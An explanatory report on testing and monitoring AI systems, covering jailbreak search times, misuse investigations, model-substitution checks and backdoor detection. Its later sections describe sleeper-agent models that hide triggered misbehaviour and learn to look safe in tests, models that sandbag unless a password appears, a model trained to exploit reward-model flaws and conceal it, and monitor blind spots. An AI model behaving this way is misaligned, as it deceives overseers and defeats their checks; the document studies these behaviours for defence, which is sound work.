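The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions in a domain, in every system they tested. But the time they needed to defeat the safeguards on biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

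Luck plays a large part in any single search. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate and the two models were equally hard to break, the search times would still differ by a factor of forty or more in about 5% of comparisons between one search of each model. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The institute also found that safeguards varied greatly between developers and between types of harmful request. Leading developers have put particular effort into biological weapons, so the seven-hour result on that topic can't be generalized to fraud or to another company's model. It also isn't directly comparable with GAO's 12 hours, because the institute timed the search for a jailbreak that works across a whole domain, while GAO timed the production of a complete plan for one scenario. GAO's task required many useful answers in sequence, but not a universal jailbreak.

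Even within one topic, results depend on what the tester counts as success. Constantin reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in July 2026 tests, with success rates as high as 88%. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe a typical model. Getting some prohibited information is also easier than getting detailed answers to most questions in a domain.

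Time to failure is a useful measure because it shows how much effort an attack takes, which a pass-or-fail test does not. A product that takes an expert seven hours to break will deter many people who would have spent ten minutes on it. However, only the first attacker has to spend those seven hours. If that person shares the jailbreak, everyone else can use it almost immediately, until the provider finds and blocks it.

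### Repairs

In June 2026 the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security startup, had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent images that OpenAI's rules prohibit. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relays the BBC's account and identifies the model as GPT-5.4. The researchers also warned that people could use the model to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.

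OpenAI said it had several layers of protection, so the whole product failed here, as in GAO's tests. The researchers needed only small, innocent-looking instructions. OpenAI investigated and announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt".

How much that repair achieved depends on what "this type" covers. A filter that learns to recognise the reported prompts may still miss a reworded version. If several layers share the weakness, correcting one can stop the known attack while the others remain open to its variants. The exchange shows that OpenAI responded to the report, but a second round of tests by the same researchers would have been stronger evidence of how well the repair worked.

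Anthropic redesigned its Constitutional Classifiers after testers found ways past the original filters, and testers then found ways past one of the redesigned versions too.

A repair can also create false alarms or weaken another layer. The pharmacy chain could check for both by saving every successful attack, along with reworded versions and ordinary customers' questions, and running them all through the complete chatbot after each change. If it tested only the repaired layer, it would learn whether that layer catches the old attack, but not whether a customer can still get the forbidden answer.

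## Detecting attacks in traffic and changes to prompts or filters

A customer who tries to talk a pharmacy chatbot out of its rules leaves evidence in their messages. If an employee rewrites the chatbot's system prompt instead, customers' messages still look normal, so to find the edit the operator has to inspect the prompt or notice that the chatbot's answers have changed.

### From a flagged message to a suspended account

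The simplest way to look for attacks is to run a filter on each exchange and flag suspicious ones. A provider can record flagged exchanges for later review without blocking them, so it can flag exchanges that it would not be justified in blocking.

Some misuse can't be recognized from any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses through intermediaries in other countries. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches looked "individually mundane". Their purpose became clear only when they were considered together with the manager's briefings, which described getting around European trade controls. In another case, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than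 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The system prompt looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was charging people to talk to profiles it advertised as human.

A flag can also start a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Such research can also lead to vaccines, so the text alone didn't show whether the purpose was harmful. But the application placed the work at a military institute, and Anthropic's staff investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its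 findings with governments and other AI companies, but the operator regained access within days.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists identifying who is behind the activity as a step before banning accounts. This step matters because an account doesn't reliably identify the person using it. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen API keys, the passwords that companies' software uses to reach a model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. In another case, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

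One organisation can also spread its activity over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic therefore looks for links in the metadata, which describes accounts and connections rather than the text of conversations, and tries to attribute the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them all together. It can also make users verify their identity. But after Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

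These cases show that monitoring can uncover large operations, but not how many it misses. They are selected successes, Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it gives no figure for customers wrongly suspended. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models, so one provider may see only part of an operation. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider stores no conversations, which leaves investigators little to review.

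### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 0.05%, about the share of real traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged. The expected numbers are:

real alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.0005 × 999,900 ≈ 500

Only 95 of the 595 alerts (16%) are real attacks, although the detector classifies more than 99.9% of exchanges correctly. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

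| Situation | Alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 595 | 16% |
| The detector catches every attack | 600 | 17% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.005% | 145 | 66% |
| Only 10 of the million exchanges are attacks | 510 | 2% |

Reducing false alarms therefore improves the reliability of alerts far more than catching the last few attacks does. The top and bottom rows use the same detector, and alerts in the bottom row are less reliable only because attacks are rarer.

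If a human reviewer needs five minutes per alert, 595 alerts take about 50 hours. Automatic suspension would be quicker, but if every alert came from a different account, it would suspend about five innocent customers for each attacker. A higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable if each one only blocks a single answer instead of suspending an account.

Counting flags by account makes persistent attackers much easier to identify. Suppose each account sends 20 exchanges, and five accounts send all 100 attacks. The detector flags about 19 of the 20 exchanges from each attacker. An innocent account has about a 1% chance of one flag and about a 1 in 21,000 chance of two or more. Reviewers who look only at accounts with at least two flags will see the five attackers and about two of the other 49,995 customers.

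That calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but often they aren't. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day may set off the same filter every day. An attacker who uses 100 accounts once each would escape a two-flag rule unless the provider can link the accounts.

### Inspecting the prompt and settings

An operator can check its own prompts and filters for changes much more precisely than it can spot attacks in conversations. It can, for example, sign a prompt digitally. When the pharmacy's reviewers approve a prompt, a program computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a secret key. Each time the chatbot's software loads the prompt, it computes the hash again, checks the signature, and rejects any text that doesn't match. An intruder who can write to the prompt database, as CodeWall said its agent could at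 McKinsey, can replace the text but can't sign the replacement without the key.

An old prompt still has a valid signature, so the signed record needs a version number and the software should accept only the current version. The signature should also cover the assembled prompt, because signing each piece separately would let through old lines that reviewers once approved. Parts that change with every conversation, such as the date or the customer's name, need a separate check.

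Signing the prompt doesn't protect the filter thresholds, the model version or the list of tools the chatbot may use. A program can check these every few minutes by comparing the current settings with an approved list. It should read the settings from the live service, because they may differ from those in the configuration file. This check misses any setting that isn't on the approved list, and it's useless if the intruder can change the list too.

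An alert on every edit is faster, since it doesn't wait for the next comparison. It should go to a second person and to the owner of the account that made the edit. If an intruder has stolen an employee's password, the edit will appear in the log under that employee's name, but the employee will know they didn't make it. On a busy product with dozens of edits a day, people soon stop reading the alerts, so it helps to send them only for edits without a matching approval.

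Comparing hashes or settings almost never raises a false alarm by chance. Most false alarms are real changes that somebody forgot to record, such as an urgent fix made at night.

An authorised edit passes all of these checks, however harmful it is. If the pharmacy's managers approve the line recommending the house brand, it will have a valid signature and match the approved settings. *AISPA* (2026) therefore proposes that independent auditors read companies' system prompts in confidence. An audit would cover only the version the auditor read, so customers would still need a signature or something similar to know that the company was using that version.

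### Sending the same questions regularly

To check for changes they can't inspect directly, such as an update to a rented model, operators can send a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. They can test filters in the same way, using a mix of messages already labeled harmless or forbidden.

If a change visibly affects a share p of answers, the chance that n independent test prompts include at least one affected answer is:

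1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance reaches 95% when 0.98ⁿ falls to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

The operator therefore needs 149 prompts. They would need only five to detect a change that affects half the answers, but about 10,000 to detect one that affects 0.03% of them, which is Anthropic's estimate for the hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5.

The prompts have to be independent, so 149 rewordings of one question about cold remedies would be little better than asking it once. Choosing the prompts well matters more than sending a lot of them. The house-brand edit might affect only 2% of all the pharmacy's conversations but nearly every request to recommend a product, so a handful of those requests would probably reveal it. The operator can write targeted prompts like these for changes it expects, but has to rely on a broad sample to detect others.

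Someone also has to recognise the altered answer, and an answer that is merely worse than usual is easy to miss because a model's answers vary anyway. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, by the formula above, 18 test prompts would have had a 95% chance of including an affected answer.

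Test prompts also miss changes that depend on something the tests don't contain, such as a backdoor's trigger, a specific language or a specific customer's account. Someone who knows the test prompts can make a change that keeps the model's answers to them the same, so the operator should keep some prompts private and replace them from time to time.

### Testing a service from outside

Customers who buy access through a reseller may not know which model is answering. Anthropic's misuse report describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude, passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. In the same report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of sending Claude almost 300,000 requests over ten days that were meant for Moonshot's own Kimi models, and of showing customers Claude's answers.

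An outsider can test for substitution by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checking whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version that later studies still use for comparison. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. If S is the average count for pairs of answers to the same prompt, the distance between service A and reference B is:

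distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

The distance is close to zero if answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. A program can test whether a larger distance could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and counting how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that an unchanged service would fail the test 5% of the time.

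In summer 2024, researchers tested whether 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers consistent with the original models, and 11 failed. Chance alone would have produced one or two failures. A company could have substituted a different model, but it could also have changed the answers by compressing the model to save money or by setting it up wrongly. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's original than an entirely different model's would have.

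A hidden system prompt can also make the right model fail an identity check. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added each of three system prompts to five unchanged small models. The shortest prompt was a single space. The 2024 test flagged 10 of the 15 combinations, and a test called RUT flagged eight. RUT checks where each answer would rank among the reference model's own likely answers (*DiFR*, 2025).

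Wang and colleagues propose looking at the model's choice of tools instead of its wording. They give a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks, repeating this 50 times for each of 20 tasks. A model's pattern of choices among equivalent tools is stable, and a short system prompt seldom changes it.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler questions, which ask a model to choose from a set of letters, numbers or colours. Each check asks five questions 50 times each and costs less than five US cents. For each question, a standard statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services were the same. The method then combines the five p-values:

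T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

If four questions reveal nothing, each with a p-value of 0.5, and the fifth has a p-value of 0.0001, the first four add zero to T, T is about 637, and the combined p-value is 0.0005. One revealing question is enough to make the combined p-value small, whereas a plain average of the five p-values would be about 0.4.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, look for changes to the system prompt. They adapted an existing statistical test. It converts a model's answers to open questions about politics or religion into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and compares the averages before and after a possible change. The biased prompts in their experiments told a model either to hold a particular faith or to believe a conspiracy theory and keep quiet about it. They also ran the test with Grok 4's real system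 prompt.

| Test | Different or altered models detected | Unchanged services flagged | Flagged when only the system prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 77.4% of the time (median) | 5%, by design | 10 of 15 |
| Wang and colleagues | 630 of 630 pairs | 0 of 36 | 1 of 15 |
| Miao and colleagues | Nearly all of 240 substitutions | 5%, by design | Up to 100%, depending on model and prompt |
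| Kröger and Barkett | Not tested | 5 of 196 | 444 of 454 |

The results in the last column can be good or bad, depending on what the customer wants to know. For a customer checking whether a reseller is supplying the right model, 10 of 15 is a bad false alarm rate. But someone worried that an employee has rewritten the prompt would count those ten as successes, and a test that ignores prompts would not help them.

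The detection rates are also not comparable. The 77.4% is for altered versions of one model, such as compressed or watermarked ones, which are harder to spot than a different model. Wang and colleagues' single false alarm in 15 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. Miao and colleagues report more than 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models, but honest service was only one of the 16 cases in that average, so even a 5% false alarm rate would lower it by just 0.3 points. Kröger and Barkett's questions matched the general subject of the manipulation, an advantage that a real monitor wouldn't always have.

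An outsider can sometimes detect a hidden prompt by counting tokens. Many services report how many tokens they processed, and a count too high for the customer's message alone suggests that somebody has added text. Wang and colleagues found such extra tokens at five of nine services they examined closely. A 2024 test flagged all five, while their own test flagged only the one with the most added text. Because the count doesn't reveal the content of the added text, it would miss an edit that replaced one instruction with another of the same length.

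All these tests depend on the service treating a test request like any other. Wang and colleagues' test missed the substitution when a dishonest reseller served the genuine model for half the requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Anthropic says that DeepSeek forwarded selected requests from certain coding tools to Claude. A test sent any other way would have reached DeepSeek's own model and found nothing wrong. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study that found software-only methods unreliable against subtle substitutions.

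### Watching a service over time

If no trusted copy is available, an outsider can compare a service's outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services for more than four months by sending each one the letter "x" every hour. They asked for a single token in reply and the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the service hasn't changed, so the method compares averages.

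In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. However, only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities it needs.

Frequent testing also creates a base-rate problem. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year per service. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Of the four providers they asked about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

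Their 2026 method needs only the model's reply. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. An unchanged model would give the same token three times in a row on one such prompt 25% of the time, but would do so on all five prompts in a set only about 0.1% of the time.

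Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services daily for 23 days, using five prompts with three replies each, and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. The other seven may also have had ordinary causes.

Neither method can identify the cause of a change, which may be a new model, an edited prompt or different hardware. Both treat the first sample as normal, so they can't detect a fault or backdoor that was there before monitoring began.

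### Attack or faulty update

If a pharmacy's chatbot suddenly starts recommending the house brand to everyone, the operator should copy the running prompt, the settings and the logs before restoring the old prompt, because the repair may overwrite them.

The next step is to find out when the chatbot's behavior changed. If hourly test prompts gave normal answers at two o'clock and odd ones at three, the investigator can list everything that changed in that hour, such as a software release, a prompt edit or a provider's model update. Undoing these changes one at a time on a private copy of the chatbot should show which one is responsible. If the prompt and settings still match the approved versions, the cause may be the rented model or a web page with hidden instructions. Repeating the test prompts with web access turned off would help distinguish between the two.

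If an edit caused the problem, its history is better evidence than its effect of whether it was an attack or a mistake. A faulty update usually has an approved request, a known author and a stated purpose unrelated to the fault. An unapproved edit from an unfamiliar device, by an account whose owner denies making it, suggests an intruder. Deleted logs or disabled alerts are especially hard to explain as mistakes.

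No single sign is enough, because honest edits vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one edit in 1,000 is malicious, 95% of malicious edits lack approval, and so do 2% of honest ones, because somebody was in a hurry. The chance that an unapproved edit is malicious is then:

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.5%

An unapproved edit therefore justifies an investigation but not an accusation. Several independent signs together can raise the probability a great deal.

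Logs record people's actions but not their motives. The xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 reportedly meant to help, and a log of that edit would look much the same if the motive had been worse. An authorised but harmful edit is even harder to classify, because its approval, signature and author are all valid. The investigator then has to find out what the approvers knew about its likely effects and compare the edit with what the company had told its users.

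## Detecting behaviour hidden during training

Suppose the pharmacy chain builds its next chatbot on a downloaded model instead of a rented one. If somebody planted a backdoor by poisoning that model's training data, the backdoor is in the weights. The chain's signed prompt and approved settings will look correct because nobody has altered them. Regular test prompts will show no change either, because the backdoor was there before the first test.

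### Why ordinary tests and safety training miss it

A safety test can reveal a backdoor only if one of its prompts contains the cue that triggers it. If the cue appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 such prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker can choose a much rarer cue and needs to type it only once.

Guessing doesn't help testers find a cue that has to be exact. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and trying 1,000 of them a second would take more than 30,000 years. Testers are more likely to include a broader cue, such as a topic or a dialect, by chance, but they then have to notice that the answers it triggers are slanted.

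More safety training may not remove hidden behaviour. The best-known evidence is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a cue appeared, then gave them standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that have made it misbehave. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their cues better, and they then looked safe in tests while still having the hidden behaviour.

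A likely reason is that safety training mostly uses prompts without the cue. A backdoored model already answers those well, so training has little to correct. The experiment shows only that a backdoor can persist. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, by contrast, faded slowly under further training on clean text.

### What each detection method needs

| Method | Access needed | Output | Main weakness |
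|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | The data itself | Suspicious records | The data may be unavailable, or the poison may look ordinary |
| Testing candidate cues | The weights | A ranked list of possible cues | Misses cues with no fixed wording and behaviour that varies |
| Probes on internal activity | The model's activity as it runs | A score for each exchange | Detects nothing until the cue appears |
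| Translating internal activity into text | The same activity, plus computing power to train a translator | A readable description | The description can be plausible but wrong |

Searching the training data is the most direct method, but a company that downloads a model seldom gets the data. Even the developer needs some idea of what to look for, because nobody can read millions of documents to find the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Once an auditor suspects a particular subject, a search tool can bring up every document on it.

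### Scanning open models for cues

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without needing a prior suspicion. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and scores each one as a possible cue.

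The scores draw on how a backdoored model reacts to its cue. Its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token, concentrates on the cue almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less random. Entropy measures this randomness:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum covers all of them. If a model gives 50 tokens an equal chance of opening a poem, H is ln 50, about 3.9. If a cue raises one token's probability to 99% and the other 49 share the rest, H falls to about 0.1.

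Microsoft also found that part of a cue often sets off the backdoor. In some models, a single token was enough. In the earlier example, that would cut the search from 10¹⁵ phrases to 100,000 tokens, which would take less than two minutes to test at the same speed.

Microsoft calls the scanner's false alarm rate low. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones.

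The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. If poisoned models are as rare as attacks in ordinary traffic, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make most alarms false. However, the scanner also lists possible cues, so staff can try each one and see whether the model misbehaves. This makes its false alarms easier to rule out than those of a filter that gives only a score.

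The scanner works less well when the hidden behaviour can take many forms. A model can write insecure code in many ways, for example, so its entropy may not collapse when the cue appears. The scanner recovered a working cue in most of the six models tested with this behaviour. It can also miss cues that a developer plants to identify its own model, and it can't scan a model that the customer can use only through a provider's service.

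Leaked training text may also be scarce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an attitude expressed in the prompt, with no fixed wording. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Another method examines a model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of the 16 models built by an attacker who had adapted to it.

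### Reading internal activity

A probe can look for the moment when a model starts to misbehave, whatever the cue is. One simple way to build a probe is to record the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of text, A and B, and subtract the averages:

v = average activity on A − average activity on B

score = v · h

Here h is the activity during a new exchange, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A high score means the new activity resembles A more than B.

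*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes of this type that detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%. Some used general contrasts that contained no information about the cue. A high AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms the probes would raise at a threshold suitable for live traffic, and the same is true of the guardrail probes Shire and Kim tested.

This kind of probe also can't certify a model before release. If no test prompt contains the cue, the model never starts to misbehave, so the probe has nothing to detect. It is more useful in production, where it can stop an answer when an attacker uses the cue.

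If investigators already know the cue, they can study the mechanism behind the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted harmless backdoors that made models of 1 and 8 billion parameters switch language when a prompt contained the cue. It then used sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the cue from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not always control the behaviour. A monitor could therefore detect a cue reliably without providing a way to switch off the behaviour.

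Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a pair of models built at Anthropic. The first turns a snapshot of activity into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the snapshot closely, so the text has to carry information about it.

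Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answers. Other methods supported these findings. That support matters because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful or readable descriptions. An auditor who relies on a single description could investigate a problem that does not exist.

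Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, states that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to the post, dated December 3, the company wants them because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, gives a similar assessment of the whole field. It describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

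### Anthropic's auditing experiment

Researchers plant hidden behaviour in a model, then test whether other people can find it without being told what it is. Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in early 2025, with four teams of human auditors.

Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective that did not depend on any single cue. The model was to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that end with film recommendations. Further training taught it to exploit many of these flaws and then to hide the objective from questioners. The researchers left some of the flaws out of that further training to check that the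 model had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to measure the value of each kind of access, but the result suggests that questions alone are a weak way to audit a model trained to conceal something.

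Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The data search and interpretability tools were both key to success. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this task while developing the agent.

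That dependence on training data is a problem for anyone auditing a downloaded model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using their text descriptions could sometimes succeed on an automated auditing test without the data. This makes the approach more promising for outsiders, though they would still need the model's weights.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery, and others were narrow, such as a slant towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then used two methods to teach them not to reveal it.

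An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. In the table, "helper" means a second model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper supplies raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper prompts the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
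| Helper supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Tools that read internal activity helped on some models, but none matched the three best tools overall.

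How the models were trained mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group had been trained on documents, which may be why having them continue raw text worked so well. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

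AuditBench cannot be used to measure a false alarm rate because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent is also not penalised for nine wrong guesses, whereas a company that received ten accusations about its model would have to investigate them all. However, a stronger investigator might do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken.

### When some of the suspects are innocent

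Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute faced a harder test, which included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, hiding their ability on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

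After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Much of the failure came from reading transcripts, where the odd habits looked suspicious. Probes gave better evidence and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but the habits caused false alarms with probes too.

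The false alarm rate of three out of three is worrying, but so small a sample is consistent with any true rate above about 30%. The team that prepared the models also designed the harmless ones to cause false alarms, so ordinary models should produce fewer. Still, many fine-tuned models have odd behaviours that nobody planted, and an auditor has to distinguish those from tampering.

### Do planted backdoors resemble real ones?

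None of these experiments used a backdoor left by a real attacker. Researchers usually plant backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces. Corrupting a developer's training data at an earlier stage has a different effect, because the poisoned examples are mixed with everything else the model learns.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this matters. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. Within each family of models, they adjusted training so the habit appeared about equally often. They then tried to identify the habit with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

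On average, the oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the habit into the model during its original preference training, which is closer to what a data supplier could do, the figure was 10.8%. The best results with any tool generally required a clean copy of the model for comparison. The pharmacy chain might have one if a reseller had altered a well-known model, but not if the original developer's data had been poisoned.

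Planted behaviour can also be too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a model to have a planted behaviour often damages its general abilities. In one set of 19 models, a tool that converts internal activity into likely words worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original model. A damaged test model could therefore make the tool look worse than it is.

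Real attackers may be less skilled than these researchers and have less control over what happens to the model after they poison it. They may also know which scanners are in use and build their backdoors to avoid them. The published rates therefore don't show how likely a real backdoor is to be caught. Nor can the rates be compared with each other, because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, developers of earlier detection methods each tested them on models they had built themselves, with their own cues and measures of success.

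A more useful test would have one group plant behaviours by several routes, including early poisoning, and another group search for them among a larger number of clean models. The searchers would not know how many models were poisoned. Taylor and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but its main test included only five models, too few to give a reliable error rate.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

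An operator who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it through training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a form of adversarial training that alters a model's internal activity as it learns. This method improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the cue. In the sandbagging experiment, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that test. Because this training sometimes improved harmless models too, it was less useful for detecting sandbagging than for reversing it.

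Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to repair than models that hide their abilities for other reasons. The repair also worked only when the training example came from the test the model was underperforming on. If the pharmacy chain trained its downloaded model on good answers about medicines, a backdoor affecting another subject could therefore remain.

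## How often random errors and deliberate attacks succeed

A language model with no backdoor and an unaltered system prompt will still sometimes answer a question it should refuse, and may refuse the same question the next time. An attacker can exploit this variation by asking the same question many times, so an estimate of how often attacks succeed has to start with how often the model fails by chance.

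### Failures by chance

To write each token, a model scores every candidate and picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters into the choice:

P(token) = exp(score / T) / Σ exp(score / T)

Suppose that at a sampling temperature (T) of 1, a model has a 99% chance of opening with a refusal and a 1% chance of opening with a compliant answer. At T = 0.7, the chance of a compliant opening drops to about 0.14%, and as T approaches 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which here begins a refusal. Because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, one unlikely opening can lead the model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise have refused.

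In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each safety prompt 100 times to Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google. About 5.5% of the answers failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Failures included openly harmful answers and compliance with requests the model should have refused.

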